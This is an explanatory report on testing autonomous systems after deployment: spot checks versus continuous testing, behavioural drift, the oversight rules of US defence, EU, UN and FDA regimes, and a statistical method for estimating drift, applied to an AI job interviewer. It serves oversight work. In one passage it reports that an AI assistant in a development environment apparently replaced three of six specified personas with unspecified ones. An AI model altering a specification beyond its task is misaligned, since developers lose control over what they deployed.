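# Spot Checks or Continuous Testing for Autonomous Systems in Use

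## What spot checks and continuous testing are, and what drift is

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions within a task people have given it. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, survey drones, and software agents that read a company's mail and place its orders. Makers and buyers test these systems before release, but the software, surroundings and users keep changing afterwards, and the behaviour the tests measured may change with them. Whoever runs the system has to decide whether to keep testing it occasionally, continuously, or in some mixture of the two.

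Suppose a company runs fifty delivery robots on the pavements of one city, each making about twenty deliveries a day. A year ago the robots passed acceptance tests in which they crossed roads, gave way to pedestrians and found the right doors, and the company put them to work. Strictly, the company knows only that those robots, with last year's software and cameras, did well on the routes and in the weather that the testers chose. Since then it has installed several updates, the lenses have picked up scratches, and the city has dug up two of the main routes.

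*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence currency" for the assumption that a pass today still counts tomorrow unless someone formally changes the system. The paper is about software agents on military staffs, but the robots' operator makes the same assumption every morning.

A second reason to test in service, which holds even if nothing changes after deployment, is that some faults are present from the first day but haven't yet come up. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and that many of the worst failures happen very rarely. In Chicago in the summer of 2026, for example, several delivery robots from the company Coco blocked a sidewalk when they all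 rerouted at once while leaving their station. Coco called the cause a deployment error, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The company mentioned no fault in any single robot, and testing the robots one at a time would hardly have produced the jam.

### The basic terms, on the robots

A **fielded system** is one in real operation, after acceptance or release. An operator has four main ways of keeping track of one, and they differ most clearly in what they miss. To compare them, suppose an update in March makes the robots slower to give way to people who step out between parked cars at dusk.

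A **spot check** is a test of limited size and duration that the operator runs at intervals, either on the system in use or on a sample of its recorded work. For example, testers might run three robots around a course with a dummy pedestrian on the first Monday of each month. They would find the March fault in April at the earliest, and only if the course had parked cars and they tested in poor light.

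**Continuous testing** is testing that runs without planned gaps while the system operates. The company might run the robots' current software in a simulator day and night, staging one encounter with a pedestrian after another. This could expose the fault within hours of the update if the test scenes include the one at dusk. It would not detect the scratched lens on robot 31, because the simulated cameras have clean lenses.

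**Monitoring** means recording and watching signals from ordinary operation, without setting the system a test task. The company's logs of hard braking might show a rise in March, but that could just as well come from busier streets. If few people happened to step out, the logs might show no rise at all. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and trade sources, treats observation and detection as separate stages because an instrument can expose a change without establishing that the change does harm. The review also describes silent failures, in which a system keeps running and returns technically valid answers while their quality falls. For example, if a robot drove perfectly but left parcels at the wrong door, its log would look normal until customers complained.

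**Runtime assurance** is a safeguard that monitors a system as it acts and switches it to a safe fallback when it is about to cross a limit. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with authority to intervene. On the robots, it could be a small separate program that cuts the motor whenever anything comes within half a metre. In March it may well prevent the collision, but the operator can't tell from it that the robots have got worse unless someone counts how often it intervenes. It also does nothing about wrong doors, since no limit covers them. Setting the limits is hard, and the guidebook lists it among the method's significant challenges.

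Sources define monitoring and testing differently, and anyone comparing their advice has to allow for it. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) separates the two much as above. Monitoring works on live data during operation, while testing typically happens at discrete points, before deployment and under controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" for any type of measurement after deployment, including spot checks. The Department of Defense guidebook lists monitoring as one part of continuous testing. Two organisations can therefore both report that they "monitor continuously" when one runs tests and the other only keeps logs.

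### Three meanings of "continuous"

Rao and colleagues work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which held three workshops on the subject in 2025. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The question is fair because the word has at least three meanings and also appears in official demands on operators.

Continuous testing can mean testing throughout a system's life cycle, which is how the Department of Defense uses the term. It combines tests by developers, government testers and users, starting at the earliest stage of development and continuing into service. The aim is to replace a few large, separate test events with a process in which each test informs the next. This definition sets no maximum time between tests of a fielded system.

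"Continuous" can also mean without gaps in time, as in the definition of continuous testing above. Official usage is often looser. A footnote in NIST's *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security* (2011) explains that "continuous" and "ongoing" mean assessing often enough to support decisions based on risk. A NIST security control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7*, uses the same meaning and adds that different types of safeguard may need different frequencies. By this standard, a monthly spot check is continuous if a month is short enough for the risk.

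Finally, the word can mean that someone or something examines every case, although the examination may be shallow. Chatbot filters are an example. Naveed and colleagues describe tools that intercept each request and response in real time and block any that break a policy.

A plan can be continuous in one of these senses and periodic in another. The robots' operator might consider any of the following.

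| Plan | Whole life cycle? | Gap between examinations | Share of real missions examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in design, at acceptance and every quarter in service | Yes | Three months | None; staged course only |
| Review of a daily sample of missions | No, service only | One day | 1% |
| Automatic review each night of the day's missions | No, service only | One day | All |
| Simulator testing the current software round the clock | No, service only | None | None; staged scenes only |
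| Safeguard on each robot that checks every movement | No, service only | None while driving | All, against a few limits |

Daily sampling can take weeks to find a rare fault if each sample is small. Suppose a service makes 1,000 deliveries a day and reviewers check a random 1%, or ten recordings. If a fault spoils one delivery in 200, about five go wrong each day, but the reviewers will wait nearly three weeks, on average, before they see one.

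### What drift is and where it comes from

**Behavioural drift** is a sudden or gradual change over time in how a system performs or acts in use, whatever the cause. Some authors use the term more narrowly. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), drift happens within a single run and begins at the step from which an agent's actions no longer match any faithful way of doing its task. A robot that sets out for the right address and halfway there heads for another has drifted in this sense. If one run in a thousand has always gone that way, the fleet has not drifted in the wider sense, but it would have if the rate rose to five in a thousand.

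The most obvious cause of drift is a software update. Ubergizmo's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw* (2026) reported that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, updated the software of its entire fleet to correct a flaw in smoke detection. Any mistake in such an update would reach every vehicle.

Suppliers also make unannounced changes. If the robots talk to customers through a language model that the company rents, the vendor can change that model. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that behaviour may shift while the public model name stays the same. A model may, for instance, invent fewer facts and refuse more requests. The tools around a system can also change it without warning. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a system with six specified AI personas that developers moved to a new development environment. After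 the move, three of the six had been replaced by personas that were not in the specification, apparently by an AI assistant in the new environment. The paper concludes that testers must compare the specification in use with the intended one, as well as comparing behaviour with the specification.

A system can change by learning in use. Richard and colleagues sketch a military system that maintains a picture of the situation from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which, and this growing memory affects what it does. The version number stays the same, so nothing in current practice prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the old test results valid, but it would also remove the capability the users wanted.

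Hardware wears, as when scratches on a delivery robot's lens gradually blur its view of low kerbs. Surroundings and users also change. Roadworks may push the robots onto a narrower pavement, or the company may start serving a retirement home whose residents walk more slowly than anyone in the acceptance tests. Adversaries adapt too, and once thieves learn that a robot always halts for a person standing in front of it, they can exploit a behaviour that testers marked as a pass. The Department of Defense recommends that dedicated teams keep attacking systems after fielding, and that testers update their test data as threats evolve.

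These causes differ in how much warning they give. An operator's own update, or a move into a new district, is a **change trigger**, an event that calls for a test regardless of the schedule. Wear, learning and a vendor's unannounced changes come without such an event. An operator who tests only after declared changes will miss them, which is the main argument for scheduled tests.

Drift can also be sudden or gradual. A bad update changes the robots' behaviour overnight, while a clouding lens changes it gradually. The **drift rate**, which is how much behaviour changes per unit of time, is measured differently for each. For gradual drift, it is the variance added each week, meaning how much wider the likely spread around the original behaviour becomes. For sudden drift, it is the number of new faults per week.

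A change in a system's conditions is easy to confuse with a change in its performance. Leest and colleagues describe three kinds of drift in machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from data. Feature drift is a change in the inputs, as when it snows and the robots' cameras see white pavements. Prediction drift is a change in the outputs, as when the robots choose longer routes. Either may be harmless. Concept drift is a change in the relation between an input and the right answer. If the city gives cyclists priority on shared paths, the same camera image now requires a different action, and robots that behave as before are wrong. Concept drift usually lowers performance, and it is hard to detect because the inputs may look normal.

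Naveed and colleagues found, however, that feature drift was among the properties monitored most often in their sources, but concept drift appeared in only two. This is probably because inputs are readily available, while the right answers often arrive late or never.

Leest and colleagues give an example in which the same input alarm could have three causes, each needing a different response. A shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and the model's input data show a drop in page visits by younger users. The shop's own advertising to older customers may have skewed the traffic for a week, in which case the engineers can wait. A rival's sale may have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the feed, in which case someone has to repair it. The statistical alert looks the same in all three cases,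 so an input alarm is a good reason to run a test but should not replace it.

Even a real change in behaviour is not always bad. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent that reorders its priorities because of new intelligence looks the same from outside as one that has misread its commander's intent.

### The price of a longer interval

The **check interval** is the time between two spot checks. Each check takes staff and robots away from other work, and the Department of Defense warns that testing in an operational setting may disrupt operations. Longer intervals reduce the lost work and the risk of disruption, but they also lengthen the **detection delay**, the time from a harmful change to its discovery. If a fault appears the day after a monthly check, the robots will make about 30,000 deliveries with it before the next check, or more than 360,000 if checks are yearly.

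Both figures assume that a check finds every fault present. The **sensitivity** of a check is the probability that one check reveals a harmful change that is present. When sensitivity is low, a fault may go undetected through several checks. A monthly test course run at noon can miss a fault for years if the fault appears only at dusk, and continuous testing without a dusk scene will also miss it, at greater expense. Testing more often also creates more chances for a **false alarm**, a signal of change when nothing relevant has changed. Staff have to investigate each one, and after enough false alarms they respond more slowly.

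The harm from a long interval between checks depends on how fast the system drifts and on what a fault does before anyone notices it. Robots that drift slowly, and whose usual fault is a late parcel, can go a long time between checks with little harm. If an hour of faulty behaviour could injure someone, even a daily check comes too late, and the operator needs a safeguard that acts immediately.

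## What rules require once a system is in use

Laws, type approvals and purchasing rules can limit an operator's choice between spot checks and continuous testing. After release, a rule might set a testing schedule, require a new test after certain changes, require monitoring, or leave the decision to the operator. Most of the regimes below require some form of monitoring, and most require a new test or review after certain changes. None sets a regular interval for testing how a fielded system behaves.

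### The US defence manual

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, or testing under realistic conditions of use, of autonomous and AI-enabled military systems. It splits the work after fielding between the program manager, who is responsible for buying and maintaining the system, and separate test organisations.

The program manager must write a maintenance plan that includes criteria for when to run new operational tests. The test strategy must include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing. It must also list the measures of performance that testers will have to re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change. The test organisations must support monitoring of the fielded system, for example through automatic alerts or a way to return to an earlier version, and must make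 "timely detection of data drift" possible.

If the delivery robots' operator worked under this manual, it would have to decide in advance whether a new camera or a new district triggers a test, but it would not have to test on a fixed schedule, such as the first Monday of each month. The manual does not define "timely" numerically, and its nearest thing to a frequency is a requirement that testing keep pace with the rate at which developers change the model. A model retrained every week therefore needs far more testing than one retrained every year. But this requirement sets no test date for a robot whose software is unchanged and whose lens is clouding, so the operator depends on the monitoring plan to detect the problem.

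The manual is stricter about test data, requiring testers to keep an independent set that developers never see. This set should grow over time. Without it, developers could tune each update to the known test, and a long run of passes would be weak evidence of how well the system performs on the street.

The manual leaves a large gap because it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. On the robots, the manual would cover an obstacle detector trained on labelled pictures, but not a route planner trained by trial and reward or the language model that talks to customers. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for the excluded methods mature. Its instructions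 to testers already include planning for hallucinations, a failure best known from generative AI, even though the manual excludes generative AI.

The manual still appeared in July 2026 in the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list, with its original date and no recorded changes. (The Department of Defense now also uses the name Department of War.)

### Waivers and thinner oversight

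Officials can waive parts of a manual while it stays on the list. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) included test and evaluation among the areas where it wants to eliminate "blockers" to fast adoption of AI. It set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the secretary, Pete Hegseth, as calling such barriers "operational risks". Since the manual implements department policy, the board can presumably waive much of it, except where a statute separately requires a test. The under secretary whose office publishes the department's guidebooks on testing autonomy also oversees the board.

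The memorandum also calls for the latest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, arguing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In effect, this limits how long the department can test a new model before adopting it, but the department has not set a maximum interval between tests once the model is in use.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that testing a model once and deploying it forever is obsolete because generative models change constantly. They add that a 30-day deadline can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then work around it. They criticise a June 2026 presidential memorandum for naming assurance as one of its four pillars without assigning it an office or money.

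Independent oversight has shrunk at the same time. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. In February 2026 the oversight list of the Pentagon's operational test office included only 15 of the roughly 110 active programs on one fast-track purchasing route. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of that route. In August the Pentagon cut the office further and ended its public reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon said it did so to save money.

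*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a second audit, which found that military AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. These reports cover weapons programs and AI projects in general, and include no count of retests of fielded autonomous systems. Still, a commander who takes over such a system would be wise to ask for the trigger criteria and the monitoring plan rather than assume they exist.

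### The guidebooks' case for continuous testing

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems is non-binding advice. It supports testing after acceptance because, as mentioned earlier, testing before release has limits and grave failures are rare. It recommends monitoring fielded systems through data logs and user feedback and testing them regularly in realistic scenarios, but it does not define "regularly".

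Suppose a rare fault injures someone once in every 100,000 deliveries. If deliveries are independent, the chance of seeing no injury in *n* deliveries is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 300,000. The fifty robots need 300 days to make that many deliveries, while testers who stage thirty encounters a month would need more than 800 years to reach the same number. No affordable acceptance test on a physical course could rule out such a fault.

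The rarity of grave failures is a reason to test a lot after release, but not necessarily to test without gaps. If a fault was there from the first day, a simulator that runs 300,000 encounters in one week is as likely to find it as one that spreads them over a year, and it finds the fault sooner. Continuous testing has an advantage when faults appear later, at unpredictable times. The choice between spot checks and continuous testing therefore also depends on how often new faults appear.

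The guidebook is frank about the costs of continuous testing:

- Contracts may not provide adequately for testing that never ends.
- The work becomes harder to sustain as systems grow in size and complexity.
- It may be "optimistic" to assume that testing by contractors, government testers and users can merge efficiently with operator training.
- Current policy does not always support a continuous process.
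- Testing after acceptance needs a standing commitment of staff, infrastructure and data analysis, and it can disrupt operations.
- Data from fielded systems raise concerns about security and privacy.

The same guidebook lists lower life-cycle costs among the benefits, because early repairs can prevent expensive ones later. Its chapters on the two methods give no figures for costs or savings, so a planner can't tell from them whether continuous testing saves more than it costs.

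Developers can reduce the retesting that changes trigger by using what the guidebook calls code isolation. They keep safety-critical software separate from the rest, so changes to the rest need only a limited test. For example, if the robots' greeting messages run separately from their braking, a new greeting doesn't require sending the fleet back to the test course. Testers have to verify the separation first, because the limited test is adequate only if the software is properly isolated.

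Software agents fit poorly into this guidance. The autonomy guidebook leaves out business systems and decision aids that do not physically act. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI more broadly. It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in input can alter them, and that frequent configuration changes make it harder to generalise from any one test. But it leaves the emerging problems of testing generative AI to later releases. Neither the manual nor the autonomy guidebook therefore covers a staff agent built on a language model, and the broader guidebook covers it only in part. Such agents are also the most exposed to the 30-day rule for new models.

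### A licence to operate

An older proposal would tie testing after release directly to what the system is allowed to do. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) at the Institute for Defense Analyses compare an autonomous system with a human driver. A driving licence covers certain vehicles and uses, and it is based on enough evidence for the purpose rather than proof beyond all doubt. An autonomous system's licence would likewise name the missions, environments and manner of use for which testers have enough evidence.

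The evidence takes the form of dependability cases, each consisting of a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument connecting the two. The licence permits more as these cases accumulate. For example, a reconnaissance drone might first get a licence to fly in light winds over flat terrain. Later licences would allow heavier winds or obstructed terrain, but not both, and only the last would permit general operations.

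Once in use, a system that learns would have to pass regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Tate and colleagues allow these tests to be periodic, triggered by events, or both. After testing, the system's new licence might be wider or narrower than the old one. If it is narrower, the operator may be able to reset the system to its original state. Between tests, a monitor would compare the system's decisions with a "normative oracle", a model of what the system ought to do. A growing mismatch could trigger a recall of that unit. Systems that do not learn would need relicensing after upgrades.

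The proposal is clearer than the later guidebook about what a test result is for. If the robots fail a check at dusk, the operator withdraws permission for dusk deliveries and keeps the daytime service running. Under a plan that only collects evidence, managers could receive the same result and argue for weeks about what to do.

Many of the necessary testing methods were missing, however. The paper lists testing of learning systems after fielding among the areas that need research investment, and it describes the design of affordable regression tests as an open problem. The test oracle is also difficult, because someone has to define good behaviour precisely enough for a machine to check it. The paper's summary calls for "periodic recertification of learning systems" but does not specify how often.

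### Civil rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in listed uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that markets the system under its own name, to carry out post-market monitoring in proportion to the risks. The provider must follow a written plan and actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to judge whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the monitoring must also cover how the system interacts with other AI systems.

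Article 72 sets no interval for checks and does not expressly require anyone to test a system in use. A provider could in principle comply by analysing operating data alone if the data are good enough to show continued compliance, but for some requirements they may not be. For example, logs of ordinary deliveries contain little about how a robot handles rare hazards, so a provider that has to show the robot can handle them will probably need tests as well.

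Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions, tell the provider about risks, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died.

Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is the main change that requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that a system learns in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them. Tate and colleagues would have testers relicense the changed system, whereas the Act lets the provider agree the limits of change beforehand. The Act's approach works well only if the provider can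 predict what the system will learn, and monitoring has to catch the cases where the prediction fails.

These duties were due to apply to most listed high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so planners need to check which date applies to their system.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as large language models, can follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter comes closest to setting a fixed schedule. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on the risks of each model and why they consider them acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to think this justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or people use it differently. If the company is making the change, it must update the report before release.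 It must also update the reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as for a model that has not changed.

Signatories also run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set themselves, such as elapsed time or the computing power used in training. The six months therefore apply to a report, and the company still chooses when to test. The robots' operator, which rents such a model, can't count on receiving the full report. It will have to run its own checks or secure a right to the results.

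### Road vehicles and medical devices

The AI Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law, much of which comes from UN regulations. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without the driver steering. The manufacturer must have processes to monitor safety-relevant incidents once the cars are on the road, deal with any safety gaps and update the vehicles. It must report critical incidents to the approval authority. It must also notify the authority of changes to an approved type, and the authority may require further tests.

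A companion rule on software updates, UN Regulation No. 156, does limit the certificate for a manufacturer's update process to three years. The renewal check covers how the company manages updates, so a manufacturer could pass it while its cars were slowly getting worse at seeing pedestrians. The UN's vehicle forum has since drafted broader rules for automated driving, which again include monitoring and reporting in service.

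The United States relies more heavily on crash reports. Under an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles on public roads. They have five days to report the most serious crashes, including those that cause deaths or injuries needing hospital treatment, and they report many lesser crashes monthly. The order requires no tests. The reports help regulators compare fleets and find defects, but they are poorly suited to detecting drift in a small fleet. If such a fleet normally has one serious crash a year, even a doubling of the risk could take years to detect.

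The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, exercises much of its control when a manufacturer changes a device. The manufacturer generally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has also let manufacturers seek advance approval for a set of planned changes. Under the agency's guidance, manufacturers should submit a plan that describes the changes, the method for testing each one, and their benefits and risks. An AI program that reads X-rays might then receive several updates without a new application, provided each passes the tests in the plan.

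A program can also get worse without any update, for instance when a hospital buys a different scanner. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, and the agency can order further surveillance of some devices. A gradual loss of accuracy may go unreported for a long time, because doctors catch some errors and never trace others to the software. In January 2025 the agency proposed guidance that encourages manufacturers to plan for monitoring performance in use. That September it asked the public how best to measure this performance and detect drift, but neither step set a general interval for testing.

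### What the planner still has to decide

| Regime | Fixed interval for testing behaviour | Changes that call for a test or review | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence manual | None | Criteria written by the program manager | Required |
| US autonomy guidebook (advice) | None; "regular" tests | Updates and changed conditions | Recommended |
| Licensing proposal of 2016 | Periodic tests possible; length left open | Upgrades, learning, mismatch with the oracle | Proposed, including the system's reasoning |
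| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | Substantial modification | Required, under a written plan |
| EU code for general-purpose models (voluntary) | None; reports at least every six months, with exceptions | Anything that undermines the case for acceptable risk | Promised by signatories |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | None | Changes to the approved vehicle type | Required of the manufacturer |
| US crash reporting order | None | None | Crash reports only |
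| US medical device rules | None in general | Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Reports of harm; more for some devices |

Most of these rules take effect when somebody notices an event, such as an update, an accident or a new use. Their reporting deadlines generally start when the company learns of the event, so a company that checks its system less often may report later. Slow drift that causes no accident can trigger none of these duties unless the monitoring is good enough to reveal it. The planner has to decide whether to detect such drift with scheduled checks, continuous tests or better monitoring.

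The planner also has to turn words such as "timely" and "proportionate" into numbers. Suppose the robots' operator decides that no more than 5,000 deliveries should take place while a fault goes undetected. At 1,000 deliveries a day, the operator has to detect any fault within five days, so even a thorough monthly check is too slow. The limit of 5,000 is a judgement about acceptable harm, and none of these regimes sets it.

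Buyers have to make some of these decisions before the purchase. Under the defence manual, test organisations help shape contracts to get access to the developer's models, training data and safety documents. A civilian operator may need similar terms, along with advance notice of model changes and the right to test the new version before it goes live. Without these terms, the operator may not know that a trigger has occurred and may have no earlier version to go back to when a check fails.

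## Estimating how fast the system's behaviour changes

A limit of 5,000 deliveries sets how long a fault may run, but the robots' operator still doesn't know how often faults appear or how much the robots' behaviour changes in an ordinary month. If the fleet's behaviour changes once in two years, weekly checks will nearly always find nothing. If it changes every month, the results of a yearly check are out of date for most of the year. To estimate the drift rate, the operator needs a log of known changes, a measurement it can repeat in the same form, and a way to separate real change from sampling noise.

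### Keeping a change log

The log should date every change that might alter the system's behaviour, including software updates, new cameras, edited instructions to the language model, new districts and new suppliers. It should also record changes in the measurement, such as a new test course or a new reviewer. A change to the system should be dated to the day it took effect on the street, which can be weeks after a programmer wrote it.

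When a score shifts, the operator can look for a cause in the log. Known changes need their own tests, so the drift rate used to set the check interval should include only shifts with no logged cause.

The log for a rented language model will be incomplete, because the vendor can change the weights, safety policies and servers without announcing it (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version name that customers can pin. Only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name refers to. One such general name, DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", has referred to several versions of the model since May 2024. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on sale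 is the one described in the safety documents.

Pinning a dated version reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a provider can still change the safety filters, hidden instructions or routing of requests around the same model. The operator therefore has to measure behaviour even with a pinned version. It should read its contract before testing, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six providers' terms restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that may discourage outside tests.

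### Repeating a comparable measurement

Two scores are comparable only if the tasks, conditions and scoring are alike. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. A change in the score on the fixed set can't come from harder requests, and the fresh set helps detect a system that does well only on familiar ones.

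*RADE* also proposes a simple drift statistic, the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different type of outcome. Suppose the robots' operator keeps 1,000 customer messages, and after an update the language model refers 30 of them to a human instead of answering them itself, as it did before. The statistic is 3%, and the operator can read those 30 messages to judge whether the change is an improvement. The statistic doesn't detect changes within an answer, such as a delivery time that used to be right and is now wrong, so the operator has to score correctness separately.

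*GardenBench* (2026), a set of language-model tests, costs less than $50 to run in full, so its developers can repeat it every day. They give the same model the same prompts at the same time of day, which is sensible because a model's performance may follow a daily or weekly cycle. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) explains that if the distribution of answers shifts over time, collecting more answers in one session gives a precise estimate for that session only. A check on Sunday night and another on Monday at noon could then differ with no lasting change in between.

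Scores vary by chance even under identical conditions. Suppose reviewers score 200 street crossings each fortnight and the robots pass 90% of them. The standard error, the typical error from sampling, is about 2.1 percentage points for one check and about 3 points for the difference between two, so a fall from 90% to 86% could easily be due to chance.

The operator can measure this noise, along with other short-term variation, by repeating the check several times on one day. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) did this with language models on shared servers. On one measure, the median agreement between readings was 0.950 within a day and 0.960 between days, so readings taken days apart differed no more than those taken hours apart. Without the same-day comparison, a researcher could have mistaken the imperfect agreement between days for drift.

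### A hidden state that moves

The simplest model of gradual drift has two parts. The system has a true level of performance, θ, which nobody observes directly. Each week it moves by a random amount η, with an average of zero and a variance of q:

θ(next week) = θ(this week) + η

Each check then gives a reading equal to θ plus noise, and the noise has variance R.

Here q is the drift rate, which measures how much the system changes, whether it gets better or worse. If the weekly movements are independent, their variances add, so the typical movement after h weeks is √(qh). For example, if the robots' pass rate typically moves 2 points in a week, q is 4 squared points per week. The typical movement is then 4 points after four weeks and 6 after nine. It grows more slowly than the number of weeks because some weekly movements cancel out.

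An operator can estimate q from a series of checks. Two readings h weeks apart differ because the state has moved, which contributes a variance of qh, and because each reading has its own noise, which contributes 2R. Therefore

q ≈ (average squared difference between successive readings − 2R) / h

In the robots' fortnightly checks, R is about 4.5 squared points, the square of 2.1. If the average squared difference is 17, then q is (17 − 9)/2, or 4. An operator who forgot to subtract the noise would get 8.5, more than twice the correct drift rate. To estimate only the unexplained drift, an operator can leave out pairs of readings with a logged change between them. If the result is zero or below, the checks show no drift beyond noise, though after only five or six checks this is weak evidence of stability.

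### Five months of an AI interviewer

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) used a more exact estimation method to fit this model to data on Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by live video for the recruiting firm micro1. The firm runs tens of thousands of these interviews a week. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of interviews held between March and August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. Their form covered nine areas, such as slow responses, the structure of the conversation and frozen video. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index and expressed it in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the ordinary spread between recordings. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month in total.

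After adjusting for a difference between two reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the index had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. The raw averages showed a trend of only 0.002 standard deviations a month. The second reviewer joined on 21 May, scored about half of each later batch, and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48, but the stricter scores lowered the raw average by 0.34, so it showed little of the improvement.

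They could make this adjustment because the first reviewer scored part of every batch. Within a batch, both reviewers scored the same agent, so a consistent gap between their scores comes from the reviewers, provided neither got harder recordings. The first reviewer's scores need no adjustment, and on those alone the index rose slightly faster, by 0.124 a month instead of 0.102. The interview date alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while the date and the reviewer together explained 16.2%.

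A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because the gap between the reviewers depended on what they were scoring. The second reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than the first on slow responses, which require judging how long a pause is too long, but nearly agreed with the first on whether the video froze. Despite being stricter overall, the second reviewer flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often. The overall gap also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90, so the adjusted path is more reliable over months than for any one fortnight.

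An operator can apply the same design by keeping at least one reviewer on every batch and having two reviewers share each batch. This also applies to AI judges, since a new version of a judge is in effect a new reviewer.

Zhang and Esposito then compared the agent's movement with micro1's change log. The firm had made three releases that affected behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The typical weekly movement was 0.075 standard deviations across all the intervals between batches and 0.086 in the intervals without a release, so the agent had moved as much without a release as with one. The largest single jump, of 0.34, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the previous release.

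The data are not enough to determine what caused the unexplained movement. Someone at the firm may have changed a setting outside the code repository, or the vendor may have updated the model without changing its name. A shift in the mix of interviews may also have contributed, since the share for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May. Some apparent agent failures may have been recording errors, because a second recording could overwrite the first when a candidate lost the connection and rejoined.

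The unexplained jump in late May was an improvement. Customer complaints were consistent with the index, as support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

Critical failures followed a different path, rising from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% in early May, then falling to 2.5% in August. A planner who cares most about critical failures should estimate a separate drift rate for them. In this case, their unexplained movement was 0.76 percentage points a week.

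A measured drift rate also reflects only changes in the areas listed on the form. For an unreleased test version of micro1's agent, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the index hardly moved because the problem was outside the nine listed areas.

### How long a reading stays useful

The drift rate can be turned into a time limit on old evidence. Let P be the variance that remains in the estimate just after the last reading. If the operator stops checking, each week adds q, so after s weeks the variance is P + qs. Let D be the smallest change that matters. The reading has lost its value for detecting such a change when the uncertainty is as large as the change itself, that is, when P + qs = D². Solving for s gives the useful life:

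s = (D² − P) / q

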